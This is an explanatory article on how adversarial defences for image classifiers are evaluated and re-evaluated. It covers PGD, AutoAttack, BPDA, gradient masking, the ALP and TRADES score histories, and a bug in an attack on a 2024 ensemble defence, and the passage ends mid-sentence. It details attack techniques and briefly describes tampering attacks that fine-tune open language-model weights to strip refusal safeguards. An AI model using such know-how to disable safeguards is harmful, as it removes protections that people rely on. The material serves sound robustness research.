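# When authors re-test their own adversarial defences: updated numbers and why they differ from the originals

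## What does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, inputs an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Image classifiers are the best-studied target. A *defence* is a training method, input filter or other component meant to keep a model correct, or safe, under attack.

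The people who build a defence usually test it themselves by running attack code against the defended model, then publish a score. Sometimes they test it again later and publish a new result, called a *self-reported update*. A test by people who did not create the defence is an *independent evaluation*. A later score can come from a *rerun*, which uses the same code, model and settings, or from a *reimplementation*, which uses new code for the same attack. Every test is of a *checkpoint*, a saved set of model weights, and training twice with the same recipe produces two different checkpoints. Later scores often differ from the first ones, sometimes because of mistakes but often because of what a robustness score measures.

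### Threat models and scores

A classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck (CIFAR-10 is the standard set of such photographs). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. If an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, a photograph of a cat will still plainly look like a cat to a person. If some permitted combination of changes makes the classifier switch its output from "cat" to "dog", the changed photograph is an adversarial example.

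The limit of 8 is the *perturbation bound*, or epsilon: the largest change to an input that the rules allow. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write this bound as 8/255, about 0.031. In symbols, the rules permit an altered image $x'$ when $|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$ for every pixel value $i$. (Other bounds limit the overall distance between the two images instead of the change to each value.)

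The bound is one part of the *threat model*, which states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. The attack in the cat example is "untargeted" because any wrong answer will do; a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. The attacker is normally assumed to know almost everything. A "white-box" attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works, following the old principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that tiny pixel changes are a poor match for what real attackers do. They keep this threat model because it makes a claim precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The threat model also protects researchers who propose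 a defence. If they claim robustness to one kind of change, a successful attack using another kind is useful to know about but does not refute their claim.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, as judged by a stated scoring rule. The two don't always add up to 100%, because some researchers count only attacks on inputs that the model originally classified correctly. If a classifier gets nine out of ten photographs right and an attack then makes it misclassify three of those nine, robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% if only the nine count as attempts, and 40% if all ten count and every final error is a success.

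### How the attacks work

An attacker could try altered images at random, but white-box access offers a much better guide. The model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that makes the loss grow. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) exploits this:

1. Start from a random image inside the perturbation bound.
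2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value a fixed step up or down, following the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has left the bound back inside it, and return to step 2.

As a formula, with $\theta$ for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the pull-back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

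If the step is 2 and the bound is 8, a pixel value that was 100 in the photograph might start at 105, move to 107, then to 109, and be reduced to 108, the highest value allowed.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD both to train a CIFAR-10 classifier and to test it. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. With a bound of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The weights were the same each time, so the drop of about ten points came from changing the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

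PGD has settings, and a poor choice makes a defence look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two problems, the fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. They propose *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's output scores, without gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein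 recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed against a particular defence. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explains the need for it with a toy cipher that shifts every letter forward by 13 places. The known attack shifts the letters back by 13. A defender who switches to 14 defeats that attack but gains no security, since the attacker only has to change a number. Adapting to a real defence takes more thought. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concludes from a survey of thirteen defences that nobody can automate the work, so a good AutoAttack score does not prove that a defence is robust.

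An adaptive attacker often has to get around *gradient masking*, a property of a defence that misleads gradient-based attacks without removing the inputs that fool the model. Possible causes include a rounding step, which has no useful derivative; randomness; and a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists symptoms that an evaluator can check for. For instance, an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, and an attack with an unlimited perturbation bound should succeed every time, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else. If either check fails, the attack is probably at fault and the score is too high.

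The same three researchers introduced *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) to attack defences with a component whose gradient is missing or useless. Suppose a defence cleans each image with a filter $g$ and then classifies it with a network $f$, so the full system is $f(g(x))$. The attacker runs the image forward through the real filter and network, but replaces the filter with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. A cleaning filter changes the image very little, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still leads to adversarial examples.

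*Expectation over transformation* (EoT) helps attacks succeed despite randomness. If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each image before classifying it, a gradient from one draw may not help with the next. EoT averages the gradients over many draws, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$, and follows the average. The method began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world, where camera angle and lighting vary. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints.

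All of these attacks change only the input. If a language model's weights are public, an attacker can also use a *tampering attack*, which changes the weights or internal activations, usually by further training, to remove a safeguard such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Carlini and colleagues place changes to the weights outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples, so a tamper-resistant safeguard needs its own threat model, with limits on factors such as the amount of further training rather than on pixel values.

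### Why a valid attack can only overstate robustness

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the share of inputs that *no* permitted perturbation can fool. Call it the true robust accuracy. For $n$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and with $B(x_i)$ for the set of all permitted versions of image $i$,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

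where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every permitted version.

An attack $a$ does not check every version. It produces one, $a(x_i)$, and the measured score is

$$\hat{R}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Since $a(x_i)$ is a member of $B(x_i)$, each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first, so $R \le \hat{R}_a$. A successful attack proves that the image was not robust, but a failed one proves little because a better attack might have succeeded on the same image.

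Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an attack-based score is biased towards making the model look robust, and that more data doesn't reduce this bias. Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, comes out too high about as often as too low, and its error shrinks with more data. The paper calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A defence can score highly because it is robust or because it is obscure, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

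$R$ can be computed exactly in small cases. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) took a classifier of handwritten digits with a bound of 0.1 (on the 0-to-1 scale) and expressed the search for a permitted adversarial example as an optimisation problem that a solver can settle with certainty. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the classifier was robust on all the others, so its true robust accuracy is 95.62%. For most models of practical interest, the exact calculation is infeasible, and the published number is an upper bound that may exceed $R$ by an unknown amount.

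The inequality depends on the attack being valid. The perturbation must stay within the bound and produce a legal image, with every pixel value between 0 and 255. The evaluator must also score the altered image against the complete defence, with every filter and detector switched on. How the attacker found the image is irrelevant. BPDA uses gradients that are wrong by design, but the bound still holds because the evaluator tests the final image on the real defence. An image that fools the network only when the filter is off is not evidence about the defence.

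A bug that makes an attack search badly therefore gives a score that is too high, which is still a valid upper bound but not a useful one. A bug can push the score below the true value only by breaking one of the two conditions, for example by allowing perturbations larger than the limit.

Suppose a defence's authors first publish a robustness score of 60% and later one of 50%, for the same checkpoint and images, using valid attacks both times. The figures don't conflict, and the second replaces the first because it is a tighter upper bound. If the later figure is instead 65%, the 60% still stands. The authors could set it aside only by showing that the first attack was invalid, and a weaker result from a second attack is not evidence of that.

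### Combining two attacks

Two valid attacks on the same checkpoint and the same images give more than the lower of their two scores. An image is a candidate for robustness only if it survives both:

$$\hat{R}_{a,b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right],\; \mathbf{1}\left[f(b(x_i)) = y_i\right]\right)$$

This combined score is still an upper bound on $R$, and it can never exceed either separate score. It is often lower than both. Take the ten photographs from before, with the attack that flipped three of them as attack A, and add an attack B that flips four. (The example is invented.)

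| Image | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Survives both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | yes |
| 8 | right | right | right | yes |
| 9 | right | right | right | yes |
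| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **60%** | **50%** | **30%** |

Reporting only the stronger attack would give a score of 50%, although the results of both attacks together show that robustness is at most 30%. Calculating the combined score requires a record of which images each attack flipped, because the separate scores only give a range. With 90% accuracy before any attack, 60% under A and 50% under B, the combined score could be anywhere from 20% (if the attacks flip entirely different images) to 50% (if B flips every image that A does).

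Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this rule "attack bundling" and showed how much scoring each attack separately can overstate robustness. If 100 attacks each fool a different one of 100 images, robust accuracy is 99% against each attack alone but zero against all of them combined. The rule assumes an attacker can try several attacks on an image and keep the best, which a white-box attacker can do on a private copy of the model.

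Real defences also show the effect, usually in a milder form. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, deliberately disrupting the gradients. The classifier got 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. The two PGD variants reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, while FAB, which also relies on gradients, left it at 79.28%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack doing better than gradient-based ones is a symptom of gradient masking. When an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all four attacks, accuracy was 18.50%, about two points lower than under Square Attack alone. The defence's original paper had reported 52.4%.

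### Randomness and small samples

A defence with a random component can classify the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. Suppose an altered image fools the model on 10% of draws. An evaluator who submits it 20 times and counts any error as a successful attack will record a success about 88% of the time. That is fair if the threat model gives the attacker 20 tries, but if it allows only one, the measured score can fall below the true score. A careful evaluator chooses the altered image first, then scores it on fresh random draws and averages the results. Combining attacks needs the same care. Croce and Hein select, for each image, the attack that does best on average across five runs, and they report the spread. For the nine randomised settings they tested, the standard deviation of the combined score ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 percentage points, so rerunning most of these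 evaluations should change the score by well under a point.

Sample size is often a bigger problem. Attacks take a lot of computation, so evaluators sometimes use only part of the test set. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and note that some of the published scores they compared against also came from subsets. By the standard formula for a proportion, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points on 100 images, 3 on 1,000, and 1 on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. The inequality $R \le \hat{R}_a$ still holds exactly for the images tested. Sampling error matters only when someone extends the score to other images or compares two evaluations that used different ones. If an original score and an update each used a different random batch of 1,000 images, they could differ by 3 or 4 points even with the same weights and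 an equally good attack.

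## How do authors publish updated numbers?

Researchers use "re-evaluation" to mean rerunning the old attack on the old model, running a stronger attack on the old model, testing a changed model, or checking somebody else's attack. Any of these can produce a new number for the same defence, so readers need to know which one was done before comparing the new number with the original.

### Four kinds of re-evaluation

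Rerunning the old attack on the old weights shows whether the original score is reproducible. A matching score makes a typing error or a lucky run unlikely, but it doesn't change the upper bound on robustness. Small mismatches are normal when the attack uses random numbers. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) re-tested a family of defences in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and did not fix the random seed in some of their evaluations. In their code repository, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, they warn users that results should be very close to the published ones but may not be identical.

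Running a stronger attack on the old weights can lower the upper bound on accuracy under attack. Better settings for an old attack are sometimes enough. Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with "logit squeezing", which trains the network to keep its logits (the raw class scores it later turns into probabilities) small. Under PGD with the usual 40 small steps, the classifier got 70.6% of 1,000 test images right. With 200 larger steps, it got 39.0%. The researchers then started PGD from 10,000 random points for each image and counted the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. This lowered the score to 5.0%, which replaces the other two.

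If authors retrain their defence and its reported score rises from 50% to 58%, the 50% still holds for the old weights. The increase doesn't prove that the new model is more robust, since the change may only have made it harder for that particular attack to find adversarial examples. The comparison is more convincing if the authors run several strong attacks on both models, including attacks adapted to the new version.

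Authors usually check an outsider's attack on their defence after the outsider has published a damaging score, as Fort (2025) did in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. If the attack violated the threat model, its score no longer counts, and the best available upper bound on robustness is the lowest score from any valid attack. That bound may still be far above the true robustness, because a corrected version of the same attack might work nearly as well. If the attack followed the threat model, the published score stands, however badly the authors' own attacks perform.

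### Public attacks on fixed weights

Updated numbers are easiest to interpret when everyone attacks the same weights under the same rules. Mądry's group, which had used PGD to train and test its classifiers, opened two public contests on this principle in 2017. In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited outsiders to attack a classifier they had trained on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They published the training code and the network's architecture but kept the weights secret until that October. They also published a SHA-256 digest of the weights file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, so that outsiders could later confirm that the released weights belonged to the model they had been attacking.

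Each outside entrant chose an attack and submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images. The group behind the defence ran a script to check that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, then measured the model's accuracy on the submitted images. The entrant received the model's prediction for every image.

While the weights were secret, the lowest score among the group's own entries was 96.08%, and outsiders reduced it to 92.76%. In November 2017 the group opened a second ranking for white-box attacks, where its own best entry scored 89.62%. Attackers could now compute gradients on the real weights, so the three-point drop does not by itself show that the later attack was cleverer.

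The group's best white-box entry ran 100-step PGD from 50 random starting points and lowered the score to 89.62%, 2.9 points below the 92.52% from a single run. Twelve outside entries, which used many methods including the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered it another 1.6 points to 88.00% by August 2021. The group closed the contest in May 2022.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same format in *cifar10 challenge*, with a bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their lowest initial white-box score was 47.04%, from 20-step PGD with no restarts listed. In August 2018 an outsider, Tianhang Zheng, submitted the same attack with ten random restarts, which lowered the score to 45.21%. His own method, Distributionally Adversarial Attack, lowered it to 44.71%. Adding restarts was therefore enough to produce most of the outside improvement on this model. The group could easily have run that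 experiment itself, and had done so on MNIST.

The 47.04% is also higher than the 45.8% that the group's paper reported for a CIFAR-10 classifier under twenty steps of PGD. The group trained a network for the contest with a secret random seed, so the two scores most likely come from different weights, and the higher one should not be read as an upward revision.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep a similar record in the code repository for TRADES, their 2019 training method. TRADES penalises a network when its output for an image differs from its output for an adversarial version of that image. The repository provides the test images, the weights of two trained models, and a table of attacks for each model. The table below compares the strongest PGD result each group listed for its own model with the lowest score from outside the group.

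| Model | Authors' basic PGD | Authors' strongest PGD | Lowest outside score | Date of lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge | 92.52% (100 steps) | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 88.00% | August 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 challenge | 47.04% (20 steps) | 47.04% | 44.71% | August 2018 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 96.07% (40 steps) | 95.60% (1,000 steps) | 92.46% | August 2021 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.61% (20 steps) | 56.43% (1,000 steps) | 52.92% | December 2020 |

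(The TRADES authors label these attacks "FGSM-20" and so on, after a one-step method, but their evaluation script runs PGD.)

For the TRADES model on CIFAR-10, running the same attack for fifty times as many steps lowered the score by only 0.18 points, but outsiders using different attacks then lowered it by another three and a half points. On the MNIST model, Square Attack lowered the score to 92.58% without using gradients, while 1,000 steps of PGD lowered it only to 95.60%, a sign that PGD was searching badly. At least for these two models, running the same attack for longer is therefore a weak check on whether a score is close to the truth.

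One row of the CIFAR-10 table is an update that a reader could easily miss. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 53.08% under AutoAttack as an "initial entry", with no date. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, a year after the TRADES paper, so the row must have been added later, probably by the authors. An outsider had already recorded 53.07% in October 2019. The new row confirmed the lower score but did not reduce it further, and its label makes it look as if the authors had known the lower score from the beginning.

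These rankings also score each attack separately, so a model's combined score could be lower than its lowest entry. They leave out many failures, because Madry and colleagues promised a place only to attacks that beat every existing entry, with possible exceptions for new types of attack. There is no record of how many people tried and failed on MNIST, where twelve attacks succeeded.

### A claim about one model and a test of another

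Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) shows what can happen when the authors have not released the weights that produced their score. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed the method in March 2018. It trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarial version of the same image. With $z$ for the logits, $\delta^*$ for the perturbation that an attack finds during training, $D$ for a measure of distance and $\lambda$ for the weight on the new term, training minimises

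$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\left(z(\theta, x),\; z(\theta, x + \delta^*)\right)$$

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted white-box attacks with a bound of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the training method of Mądry and colleagues.

The ALP authors released code and trained models that July. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested one of these models and reported the results the same month in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They began with the evaluation code that the ALP authors had supplied and found that accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and chose the attacker's target class for 98.6%. (For the remaining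 0.8%, it chose some other wrong class.)

An untargeted attack, which is easier for the attacker, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues give this number in the description of their code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, but lead with the 0.6% in their paper because the ALP authors had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. A reader who sees the two numbers separately could mistake one for a correction of the other, although both come from the same analysis of the same model.

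The ALP authors replied in private correspondence, which Engstrom and colleagues summarise. They acknowledged the 0.6% result for the released model, but said that the scores in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating when Engstrom and colleagues published. The 0.6% is an upper bound only for the released weights, so it does not refute the original 27.9%, but nobody outside the team could test that figure by attacking the models behind it.

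The attack did not formally refute the 27.9%, but it removed most of the reason to believe it. The released model was the authors' own implementation of the defence, and it had almost no robustness. The supplied evaluation code, at its default setting, was too weak to reveal this. If the authors had used similar settings for the paper, their unreleased models could have had the same problem. They could have settled the matter by running a long PGD attack on those models and publishing the weights and the score. The abstract of the ALP paper still gives 27.9%.

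Mosbach and colleagues raised a different objection to the test. According to them, Engstrom and colleagues had attacked a model trained with ALP on clean examples only, whereas the ALP paper mainly recommended combining the method with adversarial training, in which half of the training images are adversarial. They ran two further experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection derived from ImageNet:

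- They attacked another model that the ALP authors had released. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten steps of PGD from one starting point and 3.6% under 400 steps from each of 100 starting points.
- They trained the recommended combination themselves. Under the same strong attack it scored 13.5%, while adversarial training without ALP scored 9.4%.

The second experiment is the best evidence for ALP, and it suggests a gain of about four points. When all of the training images were adversarial, the gain was only 0.2 points, or two images in the sample of 1,000, and ALP lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether ALP had added any real robustness beyond adversarial training or had only made the attack's search harder. They trained their own models with the recipe, so their experiment doesn't show whether the original unreleased models would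 have done better.

By the end of 2018, a reader could find accuracies of 27.9%, 0.6%, 3.6% and 13.5% for "ALP", each for a different set of weights. An update that names the defence but not the checkpoint could refer to any of the four sets.

### Where a new number appears

Even a clear update may never reach people who read the original paper. Much depends on where the authors publish it.

| Place | Does the old number stay visible? | Would a reader of the original paper learn of the change? |
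|---|---|---|
| New arXiv version | Yes, in the earlier version | Yes on arXiv, if the authors flag it; no from a saved copy or the conference version |
| Note in a code repository | Only if the authors leave it there, or in the file's edit history | Only by visiting the repository |
| Stand-alone technical note | Yes, in the untouched original paper | Only through a search or a later citation |
| Reply printed in an attack paper | Yes, in the original and often in the attack paper too | Only by finding the attack paper |
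| Leaderboard entry | Depends on the columns | Only by looking the defence up |
| Withdrawal | On arXiv, yes; elsewhere, not always | Yes, if the notice is on the paper's own page |

arXiv, the public archive where many machine-learning papers first appear, keeps every version of a paper and opens the newest one by default. This makes it the best of these places for correcting a number, since someone who follows an old link will normally see the new score. But authors don't have to describe what they changed. If they replace one figure in a table without comment, a new reader has no reason to open the earlier version, and a returning reader has no reason to reread the table.

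Repositories are easier to update than papers, but the quality of their records varies. Madry and colleagues date each announcement and nearly every attack, so a reader can reconstruct when each score fell. The AutoAttack row in the TRADES table has no date, so a reader can't tell from the table when that score fell. Both repositories keep the weights, rules and scores together, which is more useful to anyone repeating the test than a new number in a paper would be.

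A stand-alone note has room for a proper explanation, but it is separate from the paper it corrects. A reply inside an attack paper at least lets readers see both sides together. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), for example, includes the Sabre authors' response to an attack on their defence. Either kind of document can also go out of date. Engstrom and colleagues' paper has a footnote describing the ALP authors' investigation as ongoing, so someone who reads it years later can't learn from it how the investigation ended.

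A leaderboard's format determines what happens to an author's original claim. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Each row has three scores: standard accuracy, on unaltered images; robust accuracy under AutoAttack; and the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation the maintainers have accepted. The maintainers welcome outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially when there are signs that AutoAttack overestimated a defence's robustness.

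A defence's AutoAttack and best-known scores may be identical for most of its visible history. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 defence, has 92.23% standard accuracy, 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best-known score of 66.56%. The last two scores differ by two images out of 10,000. According to a note on RobustBench, the lower figure comes from the original evaluation, in which the authors added a further attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. They tested their own defence slightly harder than the standard test does, and RobustBench credits them for it in its ranking.

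RobustBench has no column for the score that authors first reported, so that score appears only when it is the lowest one known. If a paper reported 60% and AutoAttack later found 45%, the row would show 45% in both robust-accuracy columns, with no sign that the score had fallen. This suits someone choosing a model who wants the tightest bound, but anyone checking how reliable authors' claims are has to look up each original paper or use a comparison that lists both figures, such as Croce and Hein's 2020 survey of published defences.

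RobustML, another public list, keeps the original claim. For defensive distillation, a 2016 method, it still records the authors' claim that attacks succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Each row gives the defence's threat model, its accuracy on unaltered inputs, its authors' claim and any analyses by third parties, so an author's own later correction has no obvious place in the list. RobustML includes only defences and analyses with public code.

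Withdrawal is the most drastic way to update a claim. Authors who withdraw a paper from arXiv post a notice as a new version, and the earlier versions remain readable. Authors who withdraw a submission from a conference before publication may leave no public trace. Readers who see a withdrawal notice know not to rely on the old score, but they still don't know how robust the defence is unless the notice includes a new one.

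## What happened when an author checked an attack on his own defence?

In a 2025 note, Fort checked an outside team's attack on a defence he had co-published the year before. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) had reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a companion set of small photographs with 100 classes. In November 2024, the outside team reported 4% and 1%. Fort found a bug in the team's attack code, and the team corrected its scores to 10.9% and 13.6%, which are still far below those in the original paper.

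### How the defence works

The defence changes what the network receives, where its predictions come from, and how those predictions produce an answer.

The defence copies each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR photograph at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, scales the copies back up, and stacks them, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, slightly alters its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. The noise is large compared with the attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one part and 0.2 in another. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see most sharply at the centre of the visual field.

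An image classifier processes a picture in layers and normally gives an answer only at the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small extra classifier on the output of each layer of ResNet152, a widely used image network, and combined their predictions into what they call a "self-ensemble". They had noticed that an attack on the last layer barely affects most earlier ones. If an altered picture of a dog makes the full network answer "car", the middle layers still mostly answer "dog". Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones. However, each attack in this experiment targeted a single layer and reduced that layer's accuracy to zero. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the layers remain when an attacker targets many of them at once, as an adaptive attacker would.

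The rule for combining the predictions is called CrossMax. A plain average of the predictors' scores has an obvious weakness, because an attacker can fool one predictor so thoroughly that its huge score for the wrong class outweighs all the others. CrossMax works as follows:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
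3. For each class, take the third-highest of the resulting scores (or the median, if the predictors are equally good). The class with the highest result wins.

In this invented example with three predictors, an attacker has fooled the third one into giving "dog" a very high score.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Predictor 3 (fooled) | 2 | 40 | 1 |
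| Plain average | 6.3 | **16.7** | 1.7 |
| CrossMax (median) | **0** | −3 | −1 |

The average gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat", as intended. But the "ship" column is odd. No predictor favours "ship", yet it finishes ahead of "dog". The reason is that step 2 lowers all of a class's scores by the same amount. With $u_{n,c}$ for the score of predictor $n$ for class $c$ after step 1, and $u_{(k),c}$ for the $k$-th highest of these scores, the final score is therefore

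$$Y_c = u_{(k),c} - u_{(1),c}$$

This is the gap between the highest and the $k$-th highest score, so CrossMax favours the class whose top $k$ scores are closest together, even if those scores are all low.

The formula also suggests why gradient-based attacks struggle. Each class's score depends on only two predictors at a time, out of 54 in the self-ensemble of ResNet152. The gradient of that score shows an attacker how to influence those two but not the other 52, and one small step can change which two determine the score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as a strength, but it could equally be a cause of gradient masking.

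In one check for masking, they combined ten small networks and attacked them with a bound of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the order above, 0% with the order reversed, and 4% with neither. After a similar comparison on the multi-resolution self-ensemble, they concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients by accident. This is weak evidence, because one would expect a jump from 4% to 22% under gradient-based attacks whether CrossMax made the networks robust or made their gradients less useful.

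### The original scores

The exact headline scores are 71.88% on CIFAR-10, from 128 test images, and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, from 512. The largest version of the defence, which uses CrossMax to combine three separately trained self-ensembles, achieved both scores without adversarial training. A single self-ensemble scored 53.12% and 46.29%. Light adversarial training raised the largest version's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

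Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their results with the best defences on RobustBench, which then scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. They informally ranked the version without adversarial training third on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100. According to Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, RobustBench does not accept randomised models, partly for reasons this case illustrates.

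Fort and Lakshminarayanan computed their final scores with AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences. It averages gradients over random draws but leaves out Square Attack, the one component that works without gradients. Every attack in this mode may therefore fail if a defence masks its gradients.

Boytsov and his co-authors had shown earlier in 2024 how large the resulting error can be. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the new network, for at most one epoch (one pass through the training data). They built an ensemble that picked one of three such models at random for each prediction. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the cleaning networks, the ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They wanted to document this failure, which had at first misled them too, rather than propose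 a defence. They also point out that AutoAttack's only response to a randomised model is a warning that is easy to miss.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* reports a combined score of 48.16% for CIFAR-100, but its results table also lists lower scores of 40.63% and 37.32% for the two attacks in AutoAttack's randomised mode. Normally a combined score can't exceed the scores of its parts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network, so the combined score probably comes from fresh random draws, while the lower ones count errors that occurred during the attack. The choice of score affects the comparison with RobustBench, whose best CIFAR-100 score at the time was between 37.32% and 48.16%.

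### The bug in the attack

On 22 November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. The last two had spent years breaking defences with adaptive attacks. The team blamed the defence's randomness and its ensembling rule for severe gradient masking. They reported that standard adaptive techniques reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

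Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the team's code in its private repository and found the cause shortly before the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December. Zhang agreed with him by email on 10 December. Two days later, Tramèr publicly acknowledged the error: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

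The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the previous round had produced. That is a legitimate way to search, provided that every round measures the perturbation from the original photograph. The team's code measured it from the previous round's output instead. With $x$ for the original image, $x^{(r)}$ for the image after round $r$, and $\epsilon$ for the bound, the code enforced

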